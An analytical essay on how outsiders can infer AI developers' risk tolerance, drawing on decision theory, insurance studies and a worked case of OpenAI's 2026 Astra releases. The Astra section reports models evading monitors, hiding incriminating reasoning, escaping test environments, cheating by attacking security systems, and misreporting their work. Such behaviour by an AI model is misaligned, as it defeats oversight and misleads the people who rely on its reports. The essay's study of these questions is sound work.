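A more plausible explanation can also be reversed and still fit the company's behavior. A company that wants to avoid a catastrophe and is fairly good at it would make exactly the same decisions as a company that wants a catastrophe and is correspondingly bad at causing one.

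Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every decision. Their result also doesn't assume, as Tsakas's result about hidden beliefs does, that people choose what they expect to be best.

Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and they argue in four steps that this fails too:

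1. Any pair of goals and planner is enough to work out the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself.
2. A few lines of code can turn the behavior into any of the three extreme explanations, so these are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation needs many extra details about people's mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for things, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
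4. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

The third step is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The proof also requires a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what that means. But even if the third step is wrong, simplicity can't distinguish a company's goals from their opposite.

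### What an observer has to assume

People judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two cards that would give him four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the four tens. Her decision fits both explanations, so we would need to know how she reached it to tell which is right. Similarly, internal documents that show how a company reached a decision could reveal more than the decision does.

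To test an AI developer for incoherence, an observer could assume that:

- the developer would rather avoid a catastrophe than cause one
- it usually chooses the option it thinks is best
- it cares about a short list of things, such as risk, capability and money
- its preferences don't change during the test.

Almost nobody doubts the first assumption, but the third is much more open to doubt. If the list is too short, a sensible developer will look incoherent because the observer has left out something it cares about, such as its reputation. But a list that is too long will fit every possible decision, so no developer can fail the test. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) point out that any test of whether people are completely consistent also tests the researcher's other assumptions. They think it may be impossible to run such a test robustly.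 Failing the test therefore shows that a developer is incoherent only if the observer's assumptions are right.

### A test that people can fail

Economists have used assumptions like these to test whether people are consistent in their attitude to risk when they buy insurance. *Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016) examines the deductibles that 4,170 American households chose when insuring against car collisions, other damage to the car, and damage to the home.

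Each choice gives a range for how heavily the household weighs the chance of a claim. At average prices, a household with a $500 collision deductible could have paid another $54 a year to cut it to $250, or saved $41 a year by raising it to $1,000. Suppose it kept the $500 deductible, and assume for simplicity that a dollar is worth the same to it whether or not it has an accident. It wouldn't pay $54 to avoid a possible loss of $250, so it treats the chance of a claim as no higher than 54/250, or 21.6%. It also wouldn't accept $41 to risk losing another $500, so it treats the chance as no lower than 41/500, or 8.2%.

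If the household also chose a $500 deductible for its home, the same calculation gives a range of 14.8% to 22.4%. If claims were equally likely on the car and the home, a consistent household would need one value that lies in both ranges, which could be anything from 14.8% to 21.6%.

Claims usually aren't equally likely, so ranges that don't overlap don't necessarily mean that a household is inconsistent. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore had to add requirements. The most lenient was that a household should never give less weight to a more likely claim. The strictest was that it should weight each claim by its true chance, with a single level of risk aversion that explained all three choices.

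Before the researchers compared choices, 541 households (13%) had failed because no plausible level of risk aversion could explain one of their choices. Nearly all of them had chosen a $200 collision deductible. Cutting the deductible from $250 to $200 cost the same as cutting it from $200 to $100, even though the second cut removes twice as much risk. Anyone willing to pay for the first cut should have paid for the second too.

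Of the other 3,629 households, 84.8% passed the lenient test but only 39.6% passed the strict one, or about 74% and 34% of the original sample. Both tests used the same households, so the difference comes entirely from the researchers' assumptions.

The researchers assumed that each household's preferences were stable and used this to narrow the ranges. *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) had earlier tested this assumption and rejected it, because many households seemed more cautious about their homes than their cars. But that study took people to know the true chance of a claim. Some of the apparent instability may have come from this, since so many households pass once they can weigh the chances differently.

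People who fail a strict test of coherence can still be fairly predictable. Einav and colleagues looked at nearly 13,000 employees of the aluminum company Alcoa, who made five insurance choices and one decision about retirement savings. A single level of risk aversion could explain the choices of only about 30% of them, even after the researchers allowed for people generally being more cautious in some areas than others. But an employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic information did. An AI developer could likewise fail a strict test and still be consistently bolder than its rivals.

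### A developer that seems to fail

Suppose a company called Dogwood releases a model that it thinks has a 0.5% chance of enabling a catastrophic cyberattack. It then withholds another model because it thinks there is a 0.2% chance that someone will use it to start a pandemic. The release implies a risk tolerance of at least 0.5% and the decision to withhold implies one below 0.2%, so no single risk tolerance is consistent with both decisions.

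Dogwood could still be consistent if it thinks a pandemic would be much worse. Suppose either model would be worth 1 if all went well. Dogwood would release the first model only if it considered the cyberattack at most 199 times as bad as success is good, because 0.995/0.005 is 199. It would withhold the second only if it considered the pandemic at least 499 times as bad as success is good. The two decisions are therefore consistent if Dogwood considers the pandemic at least about 2.5 times as bad as the cyberattack, which is easy to believe if the cyberattack would cost money and the pandemic would kill millions of people. They would also be consistent if the harms were equally bad but Dogwood expected to gain at least about 2.5 times as much from the first model.

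A third decision could rule out severity as the explanation. If Dogwood released another model that offered the same gain and had a 0.3% chance of causing the same pandemic, it would have accepted a higher risk of that pandemic than the 0.2% it had refused.

Comparing harms of similar size is a good idea anyway. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles with the limits they chose on their liability insurance, where much more money was at stake. Households that were more cautious than others in one choice tended to be more cautious in another only when the stakes were similar. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. A developer that treats a billion-dollar cyberattack differently from a global pandemic may be doing what ordinary households do.

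Dogwood's decisions could also be consistent if the observer's estimates are wrong. Suppose the managers' actual beliefs could be from half to twice the recorded figures. They might then have put the first model's risk as low as 0.25% and the second's as high as 0.4%, so any tolerance from 0.25% up to 0.4% would fit both decisions. The decisions could be consistent even if each figure were off by only a factor of 1.6.

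Published estimates are often much vaguer than that. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised one of its risk estimates from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The change shows that Anthropic became more worried, but the words could describe a twofold or a tenfold increase.

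The observer should decide in advance how much to allow for each explanation, so that Dogwood has a real chance of failing the test. Suppose its managers said before the decisions that the gains would be equal, that a pandemic would be 1.5 times as bad as the cyberattack, and that their estimates were accurate to within 10%. Dogwood would then fail, because even with the most favorable estimates, its decisions would be coherent only if the pandemic were about twice as bad as the cyberattack.

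### When the developer is several people

A company can fail such a test even if everyone who works there is consistent. Suppose Dogwood's three directors must decide whether to release a model to everyone, release it only to selected customers or hold it back. Ana wants as many people as possible to benefit. Ben thinks a limited release is a sensible compromise and a full release is the most dangerous option. Chloe wants to hold the model back, but she thinks a limited release would give a few powerful customers an unfair advantage without making anyone much safer.

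| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Full release | Limited release | Hold back |
| Ben | Limited release | Hold back | Full release |
| Chloe | Hold back | Full release | Limited release |

Ana and Chloe outvote Ben to choose a full release over a limited one. Ana and Ben outvote Chloe to choose a limited release over holding back. But Ben and Chloe outvote Ana to choose holding back over a full release. This circle of votes is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it.

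The result then depends on the order of the votes. If the directors first choose between a full and a limited release, and then compare the winner with holding back, they hold the model back. If they start with limited release against holding back, they end up with a full release. If they start with full release against holding back, they end up with a limited one. An observer could see Dogwood as cautious, bold or moderate depending on the order the chair chose, because the board has no stable ranking of the options even though each director does.

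Cycles need at least three options. When the only question is whether to release a model at a given risk, a majority vote gives a clear answer, but the answer can change with the people voting. Suppose Dogwood has five directors instead, with risk tolerances of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%. They approve a model with a 0.5% risk by three votes to two. Then the director with the 2% tolerance retires and is replaced by someone with a tolerance of 0.1%. The new board rejects a model with a 0.2% risk by three votes to two. The change in membership is enough to produce the two decisions that looked incoherent earlier, even if cyberattacks and pandemics are equally bad. It lowered the board's risk tolerance from 0.5% to 0.1%, although no director's own tolerance changed.

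An observer therefore needs to know who made each decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The chief executive and this officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a release seemed to reflect a higher risk tolerance than the policy, that could be because different people were responsible for each. Similarly, some of the households that failed the insurance test may have been couples in which one person insured the car and the other insured the home.

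### Telling convenience from learning

A developer might promise extra safeguards once its models reach a capability threshold, then raise the threshold just before a model gets there. It may have learned that the old threshold was in the wrong place, or it may move any threshold that would constrain it. In the second case its decisions are coherent, because it is pursuing a capability target and the threshold never controlled what it built.

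The timing of the change is some evidence, but it's easy to overrate. If a company releases a model every two months, about half the changes made at random times will fall in the month before a release. The observer should count a change only if the next model would have broken the old rules. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated that standard for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. The same change made a year earlier would have looked less like convenience.

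It also matters whether the developer gave its reasons beforehand. A company that says in January that it will relax a rule if a certain test proves unreliable, and relaxes it in June after finding that it is, has probably learned something. Anthropic published its reason for the May 2025 change along with the change, saying that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be true, but the company could have found the argument after deciding to make the change.

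In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, which fits the clause about competitors that had been in its policy since 2024. But by its own account, the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

Finally, the observer can check whether the developer ever makes its rules stricter. A company that revises its rules only in response to evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go. If it expected tomorrow's evidence to show that a threshold was too strict, it could relax the threshold today. If revisions in each direction are equally likely, the chance that six in a row relax the rules is 1 in 64. This is a rough guide, because a company could reasonably start with very strict rules and relax them in many small steps, while accepting a small chance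 of having to tighten them a lot.

Anthropic's records show changes in both directions:

| Date | Change | Effect | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations after six months of improvements to a model instead of three | Looser | Teams were doing frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones |
| October 2024 | New threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research | Stricter | Progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate risks |
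| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programs | Stricter | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| May 2025 | No protection required against sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model |
| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for outside reviews of risk reports | Stricter | None in its log |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |

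But a stricter rule is good evidence of caution only if it makes the company give something up. A company gives up little by announcing a new threshold for abilities that no model has yet. In early February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had still not crossed its lower threshold for automating AI research, more than a year after it first added a threshold of this kind.

Anthropic's next changes are the best test of whether it moves thresholds for convenience. On February 10, it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold, which was roughly the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. GovAI notes that Anthropic also dropped a commitment, tied to the lower threshold, to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.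 In April, it clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the remaining threshold. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

Each of these changes made the threshold harder to reach or ruled out a reading that would have made it easier to reach. But Anthropic had publicly discussed the difficulty before the February change, and it explained the later ones. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) included a section on the updated threshold, so the company wasn't hiding the revisions.

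In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It could easily have used that distinction as an excuse to wait. A company determined never to cross the threshold would probably have redefined it again, but the July version was still in effect on December 2.

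The announcement would be more impressive if it had greater consequences for Anthropic. GovAI explains that under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit reaching one. Under the new policy, Anthropic must pursue a list of safety goals, but it has to delay its models only in certain competitive situations. Its admission that it has crossed the threshold is therefore better evidence that it is honest about its models' capabilities than that it would stop building them.

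## A worked case: OpenAI's Astra models, August to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI slowed work on one Astra model, released it, held back its successor and then released the next one. This sequence is better evidence of its risk tolerance than a series of launches would be, because OpenAI sometimes held back and sometimes went ahead, and gave reasons for its decisions. But nobody wrote down beforehand what OpenAI would do if it were following a risk target or a capability target, so almost any explanation is now easy to fit to those decisions.

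### What OpenAI decided and when

On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the unreleased Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests, and it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High", the level below Critical. Its Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risks from a Critical model even during development.

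On August 18, OpenAI described a wider slowdown and gave two reasons for it: the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra. The two-week pause in training probably began as a response to the breach, in which Astra had no part. The pause seems to have ended by August 18, so it must have started by August 4, before the company reached its Critical finding about Astra. An observer who treated the pause as a reaction to that finding would be attributing it to the wrong event.

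On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Selected organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

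On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

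OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on November 17. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms the date.

### What is public about each decision

OpenAI did not give a probability of catastrophe with any of these decisions. It did publish other information that bears on them:

| Decision | Perceived risk | Options considered | Counterfactual risk | Delay cost |
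|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7: pause some work on Astra | Critical capability possible. **Gap:** probability of harm | Continue only the work that met the new rules. **Gap:** whether it considered a full stop | **Gap:** no estimate | **Gap:** no estimate |
| August 18: keep the largest run on hold | "Growing risks". **Gap:** probability of harm | Train on a smaller scale first. **Gap:** how long it was prepared to wait | **Gap:** no estimate | "Great cost and delays". **Gap:** amount |
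| September 3: release GPT-6 Astra | Risk "sufficiently" minimized, with many test results. **Gap:** probability of harm | Release in stages, with limited cyber access. **Gap:** whether it considered waiting longer | Attackers expected to get similar abilities eventually. **Gap:** when, and how likely harm would be | Slower releases than rivals. **Gap:** OpenAI's own estimate |
| September 28: hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse than its predecessor in two respects. **Gap:** scores and probability of harm | **Gap:** whether it considered a limited release | **Gap:** no estimate | A missed October launch. **Gap:** amount |
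| November 17: release GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but worse on some measures. **Gap:** probability of harm | Release with stronger safeguards. **Gap:** alternatives it rejected | **Gap:** no estimate | Stricter requirements slowing releases. **Gap:** amount |

The test results for GPT-6 Astra are the most detailed evidence about perceived risk. In one test, the model refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

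But GPT-6 Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in all settings.

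An outsider can't work out from these results how much risk OpenAI perceived. Suppose OpenAI thought GPT-6 Astra was half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to attempt a serious attack, but four times as likely to succeed if it tried. The perceived risk would then have doubled, even though the model was better behaved.

A few of OpenAI's statements hint at how it views counterfactual risk. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage, and urges companies to fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. So it apparently believes that holding back its own models would only delay attackers from getting these abilities. Waiting would also delay help for defenders. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted even the limits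 on GPT-6 Astra would block some legitimate security work.

Delay probably cost OpenAI much more in some decisions than in others. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. By September, its releases had fallen behind its rivals' pace, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it had been offering GPT-6 Astra for less than four weeks, so it was forgoing an upgrade to a flagship it could still sell. It also had other products. The day after the hold, it added information to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a safety document for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and its *Safety* news page dates the launch of GPT-6 Cyber to November 5.

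### How outside experts read the September delay

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, three researchers welcomed the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra but drew different lessons from it. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people were debating the decision, since a carmaker wouldn't release a car knowing that its brakes sometimes failed. This comparison treats OpenAI's bar as a fixed safety standard, much like a risk target. But Baronchelli added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that, an outsider can't tell whether the bar corresponds to a risk of one in a hundred or one in a million.

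Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford was glad that companies were willing to stop a release, but wanted a way to find out how they made such decisions. He argued that the decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more skeptical about companies' promises, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". On that view, one delayed model is weak evidence that OpenAI will be cautious next time.

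Barez's request is the most useful for estimating risk tolerance. If OpenAI's rule was to hold back any model that did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope, the hold would have been automatic and might have happened even if managers thought the risk of catastrophe was negligible. If managers instead overruled staff who wanted to release the model, the hold would be much better evidence that the managers were cautious.

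OpenAI's framework describes who takes part in such decisions but leaves this question open. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them.

### What each explanation predicted

A developer with a risk target would slow down when its estimate of the risk rose above its limit, and go ahead once safeguards had brought the risk back below it. OpenAI's decisions in August and September fit this pattern, but they don't show how strict the limit was. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". It also reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and a much bolder company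 might have slowed down after that too.

The November release is harder to explain with a risk target. If OpenAI always builds the most capable model that its limit allows, GPT-6 Astra was already at the limit, and GPT-6.2 Astra could not be riskier. But the newer model was more capable. According to OpenAI's safety findings, reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and better at evading monitoring in some tests. A risk target explains the release only if OpenAI thought its stronger safeguards offset the added capability and these worse results. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean that the company is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. OpenAI may disagree, and estimating its tolerance depends on what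 OpenAI itself believes.

A trade-off rule fits every decision, partly because few decisions would contradict it. If GPT-6.2 Astra was riskier than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI may have thought it was useful enough to justify the added risk. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks at lower cost. The limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities also seem to trade usefulness for safety, but a developer with a risk target would accept the same limits if they were the least burdensome way to stay within its target. To distinguish the two rules, an observer would need a case where only the benefits changed, and the sequence doesn't include one.

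If OpenAI had a capability target, we would expect it to reach its planned level of capability after a short delay at most. On August 10, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still meant to release Astra eventually, and OpenAI released it 27 days after announcing the slowdown. The September hold is harder to explain this way. OpenAI gave up an October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and its next flagship came out between 17 and 47 days after that launch would have happened, depending on the day in October OpenAI had planned. A developer with a capability target could have had that much time to spare. OpenAI also didn't settle for less capability, since GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol were the most capable models it had released for cybersecurity. Its target might also concern what it can build and use internally, and a hold on a public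 launch is little evidence about that.

Outside pressure could have contributed to any of the delays. In August, US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents at several companies, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the September hold within a wider push in the industry to slow down. A company that mainly wanted to impress outsiders would choose delays that were easy to see and did its business little harm. The September hold may have done fairly little harm, but OpenAI confirmed it only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. This is slight evidence against a publicity stunt, though the newspaper may have published its report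 before a planned announcement. On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

A more cynical version of this explanation is that OpenAI exaggerated Astra's abilities to look responsible. The test results that OpenAI published on September 1 count against this. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In a second test, it had used two more unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers, who could check that they were real. Outsiders otherwise had to take OpenAI's word for the results. The second test also gave Astra more cyber access than ordinary users get, so it shows what the model can do but doesn't establish how dangerous the released version is.

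Finally, if OpenAI's decisions about risk were incoherent, it would sooner or later release a model it considered riskier than one it had held back, with no extra benefit to justify the risk. The best candidate for such a release is GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its actions less accurately than GPT-6 Astra did, and GPT-6.2 Astra was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of reporting. But the second decline may have been smaller, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have been better at staying within its authorized scope. To apply the test that the imaginary company Dogwood failed, an observer would need OpenAI's risk estimates for both models. Even their scores on the same reporting tests would help.

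### What the sequence rules out

The September hold shows that OpenAI doesn't release every model it develops for launch, and that it wasn't committed to releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October whatever the tests showed. The two releases show that its risk tolerance was above zero, provided that it saw at least some risk in them. It apparently did, since it promised before the first release to be transparent about "what risks remain".

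OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The release also rules out a policy that Jain's explanation might suggest, which is to hold back any model that does worse than its predecessor on a safety measure. OpenAI must either give some measures more weight than others or let improvements in one make up for declines in another.

A capability target is less likely than it was before September, but the sequence doesn't rule it out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer with a risk target or a trade-off rule had a 50% chance of holding back a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, and one with a capability target had a 20% chance. The hold would then multiply the odds against a capability target by 2.5. The August slowdown adds less evidence than a second independent case would, because the Hugging Face breach could have influenced both decisions.

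### Two ranges for OpenAI's tolerance

To put bounds on OpenAI's tolerance, an observer first has to choose a catastrophe. Take a cyberattack that kills or gravely injures thousands of people within a year of a model's release. The observer must then make assumptions about the missing figures. Here are two possible sets:

| Assumption | Narrow set | Loose set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's perceived risk from releasing GPT-6 Astra | Between 0.01% and 1% | Between 0.01% and 1% |
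| Its perceived risk from GPT-6.1 Astra | More than for GPT-6 Astra, but at most twice as much | Unknown |
| Why it held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Risk alone | Risk, reputation or both |
| Its tolerance | The same for every decision | Can change with the delay cost |
| **Range for its tolerance** | **Between 0.01% and 2%** | **At least 0.01% in September, with no maximum** |

The range from 0.01% to 1% is a guess, and OpenAI might consider it far too high or too low. The assumption that GPT-6.1 Astra was at most twice as risky is based on the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests that the model came close.

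Under the narrow set, almost all the uncertainty comes from not knowing OpenAI's risk estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI revealed that this estimate was 0.1%, its tolerance would have to be between 0.1% and 0.2%. If OpenAI also thought that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was 1.5 times as risky as GPT-6 Astra, the range would narrow to between 0.15% and 0.2%.

The weakest assumption in the narrow set is that OpenAI's tolerance stayed the same. OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra when it held back the next version, so waiting may have hurt it little. By mid-November, another delay could have hurt it much more. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 launch, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

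By the formula for delay cost, OpenAI's risk tolerance would double between September and November if it lost nothing by waiting in September, but by waiting in November lost as much as a successful release was worth. If its tolerance rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, OpenAI would refuse a 0.15% risk in September and accept the same risk in November, without caring any less about catastrophe.

The loose set allows for this, but it gives a range that is almost useless. It also leaves open whether OpenAI accepted any added risk, since the company may have thought that attackers would use other models if it held GPT-6 Astra back.

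### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of "exploitation risks", according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026). Only selected organizations could use it. Five months later, OpenAI offered ordinary subscribers GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI tolerates more risk than Anthropic.

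The two decisions don't establish that OpenAI tolerates more risk than Anthropic. If Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of risk, its tolerance must have been lower than the risk it saw in a general release. OpenAI's tolerance must have been at least as high as the risk it saw in releasing GPT-6 Astra with safeguards. Suppose Anthropic estimated its risk at 1% and OpenAI estimated its own at 0.2%. Anthropic's tolerance could then be 0.9% and OpenAI's 0.3%, or Anthropic's could be 0.1% and OpenAI's 2%. OpenAI's tolerance would have to be higher only if its risk estimate was at least as high as Anthropic's.

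OpenAI could easily have thought its release was the safer one, even if its model was better at hacking. It had trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse most harmful cyber requests and added monitoring that could stop suspicious activity. Defenders had also had five more months to prepare. OpenAI's decision was closer to Anthropic's than it first appears, because both companies restricted their releases, Anthropic by limiting who could use its model and OpenAI by limiting what most users could do with its own.

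Other circumstances differed too. OpenAI may have expected less from a delay in September than Anthropic did from one in April, because rivals had had more time to catch up. And if Anthropic was short of computing power, as some people suspected, it couldn't have served everyone anyway, so it may have given up little by restricting access.

For a fairer comparison, an auditor could ask each company to estimate the risk from both models under a general release and under a limited one. If Anthropic gave a higher estimate for the same model and release, different beliefs about the danger could explain the companies' different decisions. If their estimates were similar and OpenAI would still release a model that Anthropic would restrict, the auditor could look at whether commercial pressure or a higher tolerance for risk explained the difference.
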